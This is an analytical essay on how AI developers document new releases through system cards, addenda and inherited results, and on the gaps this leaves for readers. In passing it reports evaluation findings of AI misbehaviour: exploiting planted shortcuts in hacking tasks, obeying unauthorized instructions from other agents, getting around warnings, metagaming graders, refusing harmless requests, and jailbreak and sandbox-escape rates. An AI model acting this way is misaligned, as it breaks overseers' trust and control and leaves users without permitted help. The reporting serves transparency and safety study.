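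OpenAI openly reports results that got worse. Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment and hateful language, on sexual content, and on prompts about self-harm that included images. OpenAI compared Instant with two earlier versions of GPT-5 Instant. It beat the August version in every category but did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot), so a comparison with the August version alone would have shown only improvements.

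OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers the October version. It reports that the company had consulted more than 170 mental health experts and deployed an update on 3 October to help ChatGPT support people in distress. OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October, more than three weeks later. GPT-5.1 Instant therefore reversed a small part of OpenAI's recent improvement on these subjects, though it still performed better than the August version.

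For some subjects, OpenAI added early measurements from trials with real users, and these don't always agree with the prepared tests. On emotional reliance, Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in the prepared tests but better in live use, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result. Both results could be right, because the prepared tests use long, difficult conversations that start with bad behaviour from older models.

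OpenAI covers severe risks in one short paragraph with no scores. It continued to treat the models as High in biology and chemistry and kept the corresponding safeguards. For cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, it reports that tests of nearly finished versions showed no "plausible chance of reaching a High threshold".

Inheriting a rating below High requires more evidence than inheriting a High rating, because a mistake would leave the model without safeguards it needs. A model that inherits a High rating keeps its safeguards whether or not it deserves the rating, so the main danger is that it has reached the next level, Critical. OpenAI ran tests to support the ratings below High, but the GPT-5.1 addendum doesn't include the scores, so readers can't see how close the models came to High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published eight months later, rates all three GPT-5.6 models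 High in cybersecurity. Scores in the addendum would have helped outsiders anticipate this.

### GPT-6 Sol and Luna: an appendix like a full card

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says they were trained with "similar methods" to Astra. OpenAI repeated much of the full card's testing on the new models, though it could have cited that similarity to justify reusing most of Astra's results.

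The biology tests show how much more information this gives than the GPT-5.1 paragraph. OpenAI sets a score on each test that it treats as a sign of High capability:

| Test | High threshold | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Questions about laboratory protocols | 54% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Practical knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
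| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Each model passed two of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treats both models as High. It then ran four harder tests on Sol, which stayed below the Critical threshold on all of them. OpenAI skipped these tests for Luna because Luna scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every test in the table.

Skipping them is reasonable, but it also assumes that a model that does worse on one set of biology tests will do worse on another. GPT-6 Sol is a small counterexample. It is less capable than Astra overall but scored slightly higher on two of the four harder tests, predicting how well virus shells package DNA (0.534 against 0.528) and screening coronaviruses for cell entry (0.463 against 0.45). Both of Sol's scores were still well short of the thresholds, 0.600 and 0.75.

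OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and Sol and Luna one level lower, at High. On a test of writing working attacks for recently disclosed software flaws, Astra succeeded up to 31.5% of the time, Sol 5.5% and Luna never. On a test of breaking out of restricted computer environments, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, while Sol, Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol each succeeded against one.

These results matter because Sol and Luna don't have Astra's safeguards. OpenAI gave them the same set as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, and refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card. A customer who finds Sol in the Astra card could easily assume that it has Astra's stronger protections. The cybersecurity scores support OpenAI's choice, since Sol's are much closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's than to Astra's. However, on a third hacking test, Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both wrote about the same amount of text, although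 GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum (30.3% against 22.1%) by writing much more. An attacker with a small budget might get more out of the newer model.

OpenAI's decision to rerun the other tests was also right, because several results would have been badly wrong if Sol and Luna had inherited them:

- **Jailbreaks.** On the most serious biology prompts, Astra gave unsafe help in 1.8% of cases, Sol in 18.7% and Luna in 27.0%. OpenAI ran this test on the models alone, without the filters that protect its products.
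- **Forbidden shortcuts.** OpenAI planted a tempting target in hacking problems that were nearly impossible for the models. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit it in 59.6% of cases and GPT-6 Sol never did, although the two have similar hacking ability.
- **Instructions from strangers.** Some models found a message board with instructions to do something unauthorized, apparently from other AI agents. GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed in 52% of those cases, GPT-6 Sol in 11%, and Astra and Luna in none.

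Models trained with similar methods therefore differed in their resistance to jailbreaks, and models with similar hacking ability behaved differently. A developer that wants to apply an earlier model's result to a new release needs evidence that the two models are similar on that particular risk.

### Two more addenda and a new product

OpenAI's newer addenda can also contain a lot of new evidence. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on harmful requests, users under 18, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, false statements and alignment, much like the main card. Its title names GPT-6 Astra as the baseline, but Terra's direct predecessor is GPT-5.6 Terra, which belongs to the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents the new model as a significant step up from that predecessor.

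The comparison with Astra still matters for safety. OpenAI says that Terra performs on par with Astra on a test of professional computer work, at a tenth of the price per token. That score is poor evidence of whether the cheaper model also matches Astra at hacking, which only hacking tests can settle.

Four days later, OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) for a model that specializes in the life sciences. It lists eight tests for biological and chemical risk, including the four that OpenAI used to look for Critical capability in GPT-6 Sol. These tests are a sensible choice for a document that reports differences, because training a model to be better at biology is likely to change its biological risks.

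Dots are a different case because only the product around the model changes. They are agents that run on Astra, work around the clock, and can follow up by email, text message or Slack. OpenAI added an appendix about them to the Astra card on 29 September. The appendix reuses Astra's severe-risk ratings in a few sentences, which is reasonable for the same model, and focuses on whether long, unsupervised work makes Astra behave worse.

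First, OpenAI checked whether the old safeguards still worked in the new product, dots, using Codex as the baseline. The safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and similar work in both products. For high-risk hacking, they blocked 87.5% of requests in dots and 85% in Codex. These results are direct evidence for the assumption that the old safeguards carry over.

OpenAI then built new tests for problems that short tasks can't reveal. In one, a dot did a series of related office tasks, and what it was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so. With five tasks between the first and the last, OpenAI flagged 8.6% of runs for moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten, the figure rose to 19.7%. None of the violations was severe, but someone who leaves a dot running for weeks will give it far more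 than twelve tasks. OpenAI reports that setting an explicit reasoning budget improved the results in the longer series.

### What Gemini 3.1 Pro inherits

Google's short cards also describe a model by how it differs from its predecessor. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 as the successor to Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind fills ten fields of the new model's card at least partly by referring to the Gemini 3 Pro card.

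| Part of the card | New | Inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Model Information | Description, inputs and outputs | Architecture |
| Model Data | Nothing | Training data and how Google processed it |
| Implementation and Sustainability | Nothing | Hardware and software |
| Distribution | Six products and services | Nothing |
| Evaluation | Benchmark scores | Nothing |
| Intended Usage and Limitations | Suitable tasks | Known limitations and acceptable uses |
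| Ethics and Content Safety | Changes in test scores, red-teaming results | Testing approach, safety policies, risks and mitigations |
| Frontier Safety | Results in five areas | Details of tests and safeguards, from the Gemini 3 Pro framework report |

Google mostly divides the fields sensibly, since safety policies can stay the same from one model to the next and test results usually change. But Gemini 3.1 Pro "significantly outperforms" Gemini 3 Pro on many benchmarks, while the fields on architecture and training data refer readers to the older model's card. Google leaves out the most important difference, which is what it did to Gemini 3 Pro to produce the improvement, so readers can't use the training method to judge how close the two models are.

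Inheriting the known limitations is also questionable, because the Gemini 3 Pro card lists problems that Google knew about in 2025, and a new version can fix some of them and introduce others. The later Gemini 3.7 Flash card is better in this respect. It describes the new model's limitations, including knowledge that extends to March 2026 in some subjects but only to January 2025 in others, and then refers readers to the previous card for more.

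Google DeepMind reports new severe-risk results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, some of them precise. On a set of AI research tasks, the model's average score relative to human experts was 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, it cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. It also succeeded almost every time at three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google judged that the model was still below the alert thresholds for AI research and misalignment because it performed less well on other tasks.

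Cybersecurity gets less detail, even though the safety buffer no longer applied there. Google did extra testing and found that the new model was better at hacking but still below the critical level. It gives no score, so readers can't tell how close the model is to that level. The framework report that Google cites for more details is about Gemini 3 Pro, so it doesn't supply the missing score.

Google also tested a cheaper, faster model for severe risks. In August 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been below that threshold in February, although under an earlier version of Google's safety framework. The new model's low price and the small change in version number were therefore poor guides to whether the earlier conclusion would hold. Some experts got accurate,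 usable information from Flash for every stage of both scenarios Google tested. Google still placed the model below the critical level because average scores were modest and it needed expert guidance for certain details. Google also published a framework report for Gemini 3.7.

### Where the chain breaks

Inherited content is only useful if readers can find it, and an addendum can refer to a document that itself depends on another. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages, lists a page titled "Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card: GPT‑5.2‑Codex". It lists the GPT-5.2 document as an update to the GPT-5 system card. A reader interested in GPT-5.2-Codex may therefore have to read three documents, and the second does not have the name used in the addendum's title.

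GPT-6 Luna's safety documentation is harder still to follow. The model's first safety results are in the appendix to the Astra card. That appendix refers readers to the card's main text for descriptions of the tests and to the GPT-5.6 card for the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed two weeks later as an update with its own sections on jailbreaks, health and alignment. The further addendum came out at the end of October. OpenAI lists it as an addendum to the "GPT-6 Luna System Card", although Luna first appeared in an appendix to another model's card. A careful customer now needs four documents to understand OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, and has to work out which results the later ones replace.

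OpenAI warns that scores in older cards are generally not comparable with new ones because its policies, test questions and grading methods change over time. The baseline can also change, because when OpenAI compares Astra with an older model, it uses the latest version of that model, which may differ from the version it tested at launch.

To see the problem, let $s(M, T)$ be the score of model $M$ on version $T$ of a test. A reader who subtracts the old card's score from the new one gets

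$$s(M_{\text{new}}, T_2) - s(M_{\text{old}}, T_1) = \underbrace{s(M_{\text{new}}, T_2) - s(M_{\text{old}}, T_2)}_{\text{change in the model}} + \underbrace{s(M_{\text{old}}, T_2) - s(M_{\text{old}}, T_1)}_{\text{change in the test}}$$

When both the model and the test have changed, usually only the developer can separate the two effects, by running the old model on the new test. OpenAI did this in September, when it reran Astra on five of its alignment tests that it had updated before assessing Sol and Luna. Small differences may mean little even when the model and the test stay the same. In the dots appendix, Astra tried to get around warnings in 17.2% of runs with a simulated time budget of four minutes and in 15.0% with a budget of one year. OpenAI concluded that the time budget had no meaningful effect on this behaviour.

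Copied text causes smaller errors. The table of content-safety results for Gemini 3.1 Pro compares it with Gemini 3 Pro, but a footnote gives the baseline as Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, the table uses Gemini 3.6 Flash as the baseline, but the footnote names Gemini 3 Flash. Google probably forgot to update the footnotes. But when a document reports only differences, readers can't interpret a change of one percentage point without knowing the baseline.

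### Change logs and silent edits

A chain can also break when a developer edits a card that later documents depend on. If Google corrected the Gemini 3 Pro card, the correction would also apply to the fields that the Gemini 3.1 Pro card inherits, even though the newer card's text would stay the same. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card also has no list of changes to its own text.

The Astra card is a good example of how to make revisions visible. It opens with a change log of six entries from September 2026. Some record additions, such as the appendices for Sol, Luna and dots. Others affect how readers should interpret the original card. On 9 September, OpenAI rewrote a section about "metagaming", which means reasoning about how a test will be graded instead of only doing the task. The revision clarified that OpenAI had measured this only where the model's written reasoning mentioned it, and removed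 a chart comparing metrics to reduce confusion. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions after finding that it had configured the tests wrongly.

OpenAI could still make the log more informative by linking to each earlier version. The log doesn't show the old health scores beside the correction, so anyone who quoted them in the 19 days after release can tell that they were wrong but not by how much. Readers also can't see the deleted chart unless they kept a copy.

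OpenAI has also used shorter notices. ConductAtlas recorded a line on the GPT-5.5 system card's page in which OpenAI said it had updated the card on 24 April 2026, one day after publication, with more information about safeguards for developers who build on the model. Readers can tell from this which subject to check, but not which sentences are new.

Outside trackers can catch edits that a developer doesn't announce, but they have trouble judging which ones matter. On 5 September 2026, ConductAtlas reported that OpenAI had removed several system cards from the list on its safety page, a change it rated low-severity. The list now ended with a "Load more" button, so OpenAI had probably just shortened the display. The four hidden documents included the addendum on GPT-4o image generation.

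## How a release is assigned its document

Before a developer decides whether to write a card, an addendum or nothing, it has to classify the release. It judges whether the release is a new model or a version of an old one, whether it is at the frontier, and whether it is experimental or ready for general release. If the release mainly adds computation to an existing model, the developer must also decide whether to treat it as a separate model or as a mode. It also judges whether capabilities have risen enough to require new tests for severe risks.

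Developers make these judgments themselves, mostly in private, and few of these judgments have a clear cutoff. So two companies could make the same change to the same model and publish very different documents.

### Rules on testing

Google's rules are the most precise. In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind promises a "critical capability assessment", its full check for severe risks, before first making a new frontier model available outside the company. A later version needs another assessment only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes that the improvement "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

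The second condition can save Google a lot of work. If a new version is much better at writing poetry, for example, Google can reasonably conclude that its old argument about biological weapons still holds. But if the new version might have reached a critical capability level that the old one had not, both conditions apply.

Google compares versions after each round of post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. The comparison covers how the new version was made, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. Google may also run lighter forms of its severe-risk tests. Because these tests are optional, Google might not run them on a version whose general scores hardly change, even if one dangerous skill has improved.

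Two definitions in the framework affect how much testing a release gets. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities "stem primarily from the same foundational training run", so a new number in the name does not make a new model. It also defines a frontier model by comparison with "other Google models". A model could be well behind Google's best and still be good enough at hacking to cause serious harm, so Google says it may also check models outside the frontier. Such checks are worth doing. For example, the cheap Gemini 3.7 Flash reached an alert threshold for weapons in August 2026.

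Google makes an exception to these testing rules for low-risk deployments, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, if an internal governance body first accepts the remaining risk. A public launch would not qualify, even if Google called it "experimental".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement "during each covered deployment". OpenAI said it was releasing better models more often than ever because advances in reasoning could add new capabilities with less training than before. It wanted tests that it could run at that pace, and occasional deeper studies to check them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the same version, calls the tests "Scalable Evaluations", which need few resources, and the deeper studies "Deep Dives". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance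 Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, also calls for scalable tests before deployment, but legal definitions determine which models it covers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, requires each of the company's periodic risk reports to include evaluations of capabilities and alignment for every model in scope. The scope includes all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly higher risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

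### Rules on publishing

A company can promise to test a model without promising to publish the results. Under its framework, Google DeepMind aims to share information with government authorities, and may consider telling other organizations, if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The framework's disclosure section does not require a public document for each release.

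Anthropic has firmer rules. Its first Risk Report describes system cards as "published each time we release a model". Risk Reports follow their own schedule. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose severe risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model, it must do so within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly higher risks than those already analysed.

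One weakness of this rule is that the baseline moves. Suppose Anthropic releases five models in a row, each 10% better than the last on some measure of capability. The total improvement is $1.1^5 - 1$, or about 61%. But if Anthropic analyses each model's risks in its system card, it might never judge a new model significantly more capable than the previous one. The regular Risk Reports limit this problem because they have to cover all of Anthropic's public models.

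Anthropic adopted an earlier rule of this kind when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, promising a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". Anthropic (2026) explained the promise on the page that records changes to its policy, saying that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgment had become more subjective than it would have liked. It kept the promise by publishing a report on Opus 4.6.

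OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to show people outside the company that its safeguards are sufficient. In practice, it publishes a card or addendum with most major releases. The main exceptions are GPT-4.1 and the Pro modes. Google's launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that an "experimental" or "preview" label can delay a release's document.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a card three weeks late

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that Google was promoting it as its most capable model yet. The documents arrived in stages:

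| Date in 2025 | What Google released or said |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no card |
| 2 April | A statement that documents were "forthcoming" |
| By 17 April | A six-page model card |
| 6 May | An updated version of the model |
| 9 May | A longer card covering both versions |
| June | A technical report on the Gemini 2.5 family |

Google told the reporters in its 2 April statement that it had tested the model before release. A week later Google had still not published a card, and Nolan and Kahn wrote that it appeared to have broken public commitments, which the next section covers. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told them that nobody would accept a car or a plane whose maker planned to look into safety after bringing it to market.

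In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the documentation in the six-page card "meager" and saw "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He said it lacked details such as the results of attempts to get instructions for biological weapons out of the model. Google replied that any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". It said it would publish a more detailed technical report when the final version of the model family was fully available, and that it would publish such reports "once per model family".

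Google was calling the model a preview at the time, but anyone could already use it through Google's developer tools, with some limits, and the company said it was making the model widely available to college students in the United States. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) renamed the March model "Experimental" and used "Preview" for the update released on 6 May.

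The May card reports the March model's results for severe risks, including that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. During the first three weeks, when there was no card, users could not have learned this from Google's documentation.

Google repeated only part of its testing on the May version. It reran some of the hacking tests because the March model had already reached the alert threshold for hacking. For weapons, AI research and deception, the results column for the new version contains only "N/A". Google reasoned that the March results made the update unlikely to have reached a critical level in those areas. This is a sensible use of an alert threshold for a small update six weeks later, and Google stated clearly which results were new.

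However, publishing one technical report per family can delay the fullest account of a model. Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.5 family came out in June, almost three months after the public started using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it contained a more worrying hacking score than the model card. In the card, both the March and May versions solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in one set of tests. The technical report gives a score of 6 out of 12.

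### GPT-4.1: below the company's own frontier

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". According to Kahn and Nolan, the company argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

This was true. The May version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card includes scores for both o3 and GPT-4.1 on six benchmarks, and o3 was ahead on all of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, o3 scored 20.3% and GPT-4.1 scored 5.4%. The gap was smaller on a test of real software problems, where o3 scored 69.1%, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%, and DeepSeek-R1, one of the best downloadable models at the time, scored 49.2%. GPT-4.1 was therefore behind OpenAI's frontier but ahead of a well-known competitor at a skill that many customers would buy it for.

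No other card fitted GPT-4.1 well. OpenAI promoted it as more capable than GPT-4o, so the GPT-4o card might have understated what GPT-4.1 could do. OpenAI had found GPT-4o's risks to be below the level at which it would withhold a model. As Kahn and Nolan pointed out, outsiders could not know whether GPT-4.1 was also below that level.

The o3 card could give readers some reassurance about severe risks from GPT-4.1, but only about risks that depend on the model's ability. If o3 was better at biology and OpenAI considered it safe enough to release, GPT-4.1 was probably not capable enough to be a greater danger. A weaker model can still be easier to trick. GPT-6 Luna, for example, gave unsafe help on serious biology prompts far more often than the stronger GPT-6 Astra. Readers had no published safety results showing how often GPT-4.1 refused harmful requests, resisted jailbreaks or made things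 up.

OpenAI has since documented cheaper models more fully. In July 2026, it used one system card for all three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and the lower-cost Terra and Luna, and rated them all High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. If OpenAI had left out Terra and Luna because Sol was better, the public would not have known that two cheap models had reached this level.

### OpenAI's Pro modes

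In 2025, OpenAI released o3-pro, the high-compute mode of o3, and referred readers to the o3 system card, saying that both used the same underlying model. Critics objected that a system card is supposed to cover more than the model, and that o3-pro's test results would presumably differ from o3's.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 Pro as the GPT-5 reasoning model with a setting that lets it work on several lines of reasoning at once ("parallel test time compute"). OpenAI considered the reasoning model's safety results "strong proxies" for Pro and did not rerun those tests, except in biology, where the reasoning model was already close to the High threshold and extra computation might raise the scores.

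There is a good argument for this approach. Pro uses the same trained model as the base version, so it has learned the same facts and refusals. Users can also get part of Pro's benefit by asking the base model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. If the base model is safe enough to use that way, Pro should add little risk.

However, the effect of extra attempts depends on how the system combines them. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request with probability $p$, and that the mode produces three independent answers. If the system goes with the majority, the chance of a harmful answer is

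$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If it prefers the most detailed answer, and harmful answers are always more detailed than refusals, then one harmful answer out of three is enough. The chance becomes

$$1 - (1-p)^3$$

With $p$ = 5%, the first method gives 0.7% and the second gives 14.3%. The same base model could therefore become much safer or much less safe. Real systems are more complicated than either method, and OpenAI's filters may block a harmful answer anyway. But a reader who knows only that Pro uses parallel computation cannot tell whether the safety results would improve or worsen.

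The issue came up again on 5 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card for Thinking only. Two outside researchers argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risks, including biology research, and that OpenAI had released it without publishing any safety tests. They had noticed the gap after spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake, instead of on GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Pro did considerably better than they expected.

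The researchers later corrected their post to acknowledge that Pro was probably the Thinking model with more computation and some software around it, and that others had raised the same problem about earlier Pro modes. They still wanted a small independent team to test such releases, because misuse depends on what the whole system can do. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mainly because of OpenAI's other safeguards. Their remaining complaint was that outsiders could not measure how far the best available AI had advanced in dangerous areas.

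### When GPT-5.5 Pro gets its own tests

Seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) stated the rule more clearly. OpenAI generally treats the base model's results as strong proxies for Pro, but tests Pro separately when it judges that the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture".

In the separate biology results, switching on Pro raised the score on a test of general biochemistry knowledge about five times as much as moving to a new model did. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%, so the new model added 1.35 points and Pro added another 6.94. Pro's total gain was still well below the 30% that OpenAI had set in advance as a reason to investigate further.

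Pro also beat the expert baseline of 80% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, scoring 81.67%. GPT-5.5 scored below that baseline when OpenAI did not give it credit for refusals. OpenAI already rated GPT-5.5 High in biology and chemistry, so this result did not change the rating. For a model just below High, a similar difference could determine whether OpenAI needed to add safeguards.

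In cybersecurity, OpenAI tested whether Pro could find and exploit flaws in web applications, and both Pro and the base model did slightly better than earlier models. OpenAI skipped a set of professional hacking puzzles because GPT-5.5 had already done too well for them to be informative. To check for Critical capability, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a lot of computation and asked it to attack widely used, well-protected software. The model found promising flaws but did not produce a working critical attack. This test is better evidence about Pro than an ordinary run of the base model would be.

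Extra computation clearly helps with hacking. The UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5's results kept improving up to the institute's limits of 50 million tokens per attempt for narrow tasks and 100 million for simulated networks. These tests used longer attempts, so they do not show exactly how much a parallel setting would help, but they give reason to doubt that a base model's hacking score is close to its maximum.

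OpenAI acknowledges this in general terms by treating its capability tests as a lower bound here, as it later did in the Astra card. Pro is one way to bring out more ability, so this warning is in some tension with the claim that base results are strong proxies. The claim is more convincing for whether the model has learned to refuse than for how much it can do. A short list of the tests OpenAI ran on Pro would let readers see where they are relying on the proxy.

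### Why Gemini 2.5 Deep Think got its own card

Google DeepMind, by contrast, gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think a separate model card in August 2025 and ran its full set of severe-risk tests, although Deep Think also works on several ideas in parallel. The company cited "exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already tested.

The benchmark scores support that description. Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam and 60.7% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, compared with 21.6% and 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

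Deep Think was also more than a setting, because Google had trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques and given it access to a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems. It would probably still count as a version of the same model under the definition in Google's current framework. But an improvement this large would meet the first condition for a new assessment, and the weapons result would meet the second.

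Reusing the older results would have misled readers about several subjects:

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks, average score | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Hardest challenges in a set of autonomous cyberattacks | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Hardest challenges in a set of key hacking skills | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Situational awareness challenges | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

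The most important difference was Deep Think's alert for weapons, but its ordinary behaviour also changed. Violations in text answers fell by 16.3 percentage points compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the score for following instructions while staying safe fell by 9.9 points because Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests.

This case shows that a product sold as a mode can include new training, and that customers need to know whether it does. It does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about Pro, since Deep Think's extra training may have caused much of the change. Google gave the next Deep Think less documentation, covering it briefly in the Gemini 3 Pro card.

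### Stated reasons and suspected motives

Companies have given reasons for some of these decisions, and critics have suggested others. Google said that it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before launch and that its full report had to wait for the final version. Bankston suggested in a thread on X, reported by Kahn and Nolan, that Google might not have finished its safety tests or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until the model was available to everyone.

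Google's once-per-family rule partly fits the second explanation, but it covers the technical report and does not explain why a six-page card took three weeks. The results Google later published for the March model show that it tested that version, but not whether it finished testing before launch. Wachter suspected that competition had made companies put speed ahead of transparency, which is plausible for a launch in such a crowded market but remains an inference.

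OpenAI's stated reason for not writing a report on GPT-4.1 was the model's capability relative to o3. The decision also saved OpenAI work in the same week that it published a framework describing the pressure of frequent releases. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether saving work was a motive, or whether OpenAI had test results that it chose not to publish.

Critics of GPT-5.4 Pro thought OpenAI had probably not run a full set of internal safety tests on it, but they could not check. It is also unclear whether their criticism led to the better explanation in the GPT-5.5 card, because OpenAI had already tested GPT-5 Pro separately in biology the year before.

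Google's handling of Deep Think is evidence against the most cynical view, that companies choose labels only to avoid disclosure. Google could have described Deep Think as a mode of a model it had already documented, but it published a separate card that included a worrying result about weapons.

### A decision tree

This tree combines the written rules with what developers did in these cases. No company has published one, and each would answer some questions differently.

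```
Can people outside the company use the release?
├─ No  → Usually no public document.
│        Anthropic: an analysis within 30 days if the risks
│        are well above those it has already analysed.
└─ Yes → Does the developer present it as a new model?
   ├─ Yes → Is it near or above the developer's best?
   │  ├─ Yes → Full tests and a full card, possibly weeks
   │  │        late if the release is "experimental".
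   │  └─ No  → A short card, a share of another model's
   │           card, or nothing (GPT-4.1).
   └─ No  → Does the developer treat it as the same model
            with more computation?
      ├─ Yes → The old card, plus some separate tests if the
      │        mode could change a risk (GPT-5.5 Pro).
      └─ No  → Could the improvement overturn the old
               conclusions about severe risks?
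         ├─ Yes → New severe-risk tests and often a new card
         │        (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think).
         └─ No  → An addendum or updated card that inherits
                  old results (Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025).
```

### One release under two names

A hypothetical developer has a model called Heron 3, which has a full system card. The developer gives Heron 3 two months of extra training and adds a setting that works on eight answers in parallel. In private tests, the result solves 9 of 20 hard hacking challenges, up from 3. It also gives unsafe help with 12% of disguised requests about weapons, up from 4%. The marketing department can't decide whether to call it "Heron 4" or "Heron 3 Pro".

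If the developer names the release Heron 4, it is a new model and the developer's best, so the decision tree leads to a full card. The tree leads to the old card if the developer instead names it Heron 3 Pro and treats it as the same model with more computation.

| What a reader wants to know | Heron 4, with a full card | Heron 3 Pro, relying on the old card |
|---|---|---|
| Hard hacking challenges solved | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20, for the older release |
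| Unsafe help with disguised weapons requests | 12% | 4%, for the older release |
| Extra training | A description, probably brief | Nothing |
| Safeguards | Current ones, with any additions | Those that protected Heron 3 at launch |
| Outside testing | Findings on the new release, if testers had access | Findings on the older release |

A statement like the one in the GPT-5.5 card would improve the second column. The developer would probably publish the new hacking score, because the setting could clearly affect that risk. It might still rely on Heron 3's result for the weapons requests if it assumed the model's refusals had not changed. Readers would then see 4% when the true figure was 12%.

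Google's testing rules would apply to the release in the same way under either name. It comes from the same main training run as Heron 3, so it is a version of that model whether it is called Heron 3 Pro or Heron 4. Its hacking score has tripled, which could undermine the earlier argument that the risks were acceptable, so it would need a new assessment. But Google's framework would not require the developer to publish the results. Under Anthropic's policy, a company that judged the release significantly more capable than the models it had already analysed would have to publish an analysis of the release's risks, even if it called the release Heron 3 Pro.

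## What laws and commitments require, whatever the document is called

A developer that can choose whether to call a model "Heron 4" or "Heron 3 Pro" can also choose how much to publish about it, unless outside rules dictate this. Governments first asked for voluntary commitments and later passed laws. These rules depend on how capable a model is, how much computation went into training it, or how much it has changed, not on what the developer calls its document. Developers still make some of those judgments themselves.

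### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, several AI companies agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth, they promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the safety evaluations, the limitations that affect what people should use the model for, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A company could leave out results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

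The commitments don't define "significant", so a company could decide that a point release didn't qualify. They also cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples, and "current" could refer to July 2023 or to the day of each release. If it refers to July 2023, OpenAI had committed to publishing a report on GPT-4.1, which was more capable than GPT-4, provided the release was significant. If it refers to the day of release, OpenAI had made no such commitment, because better models were already available. OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" fits the second reading.

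The White House commitment doesn't specify when a report is due either, although critics accused Google of breaking its promises when the Gemini 2.5 Pro card came out three weeks after the model.

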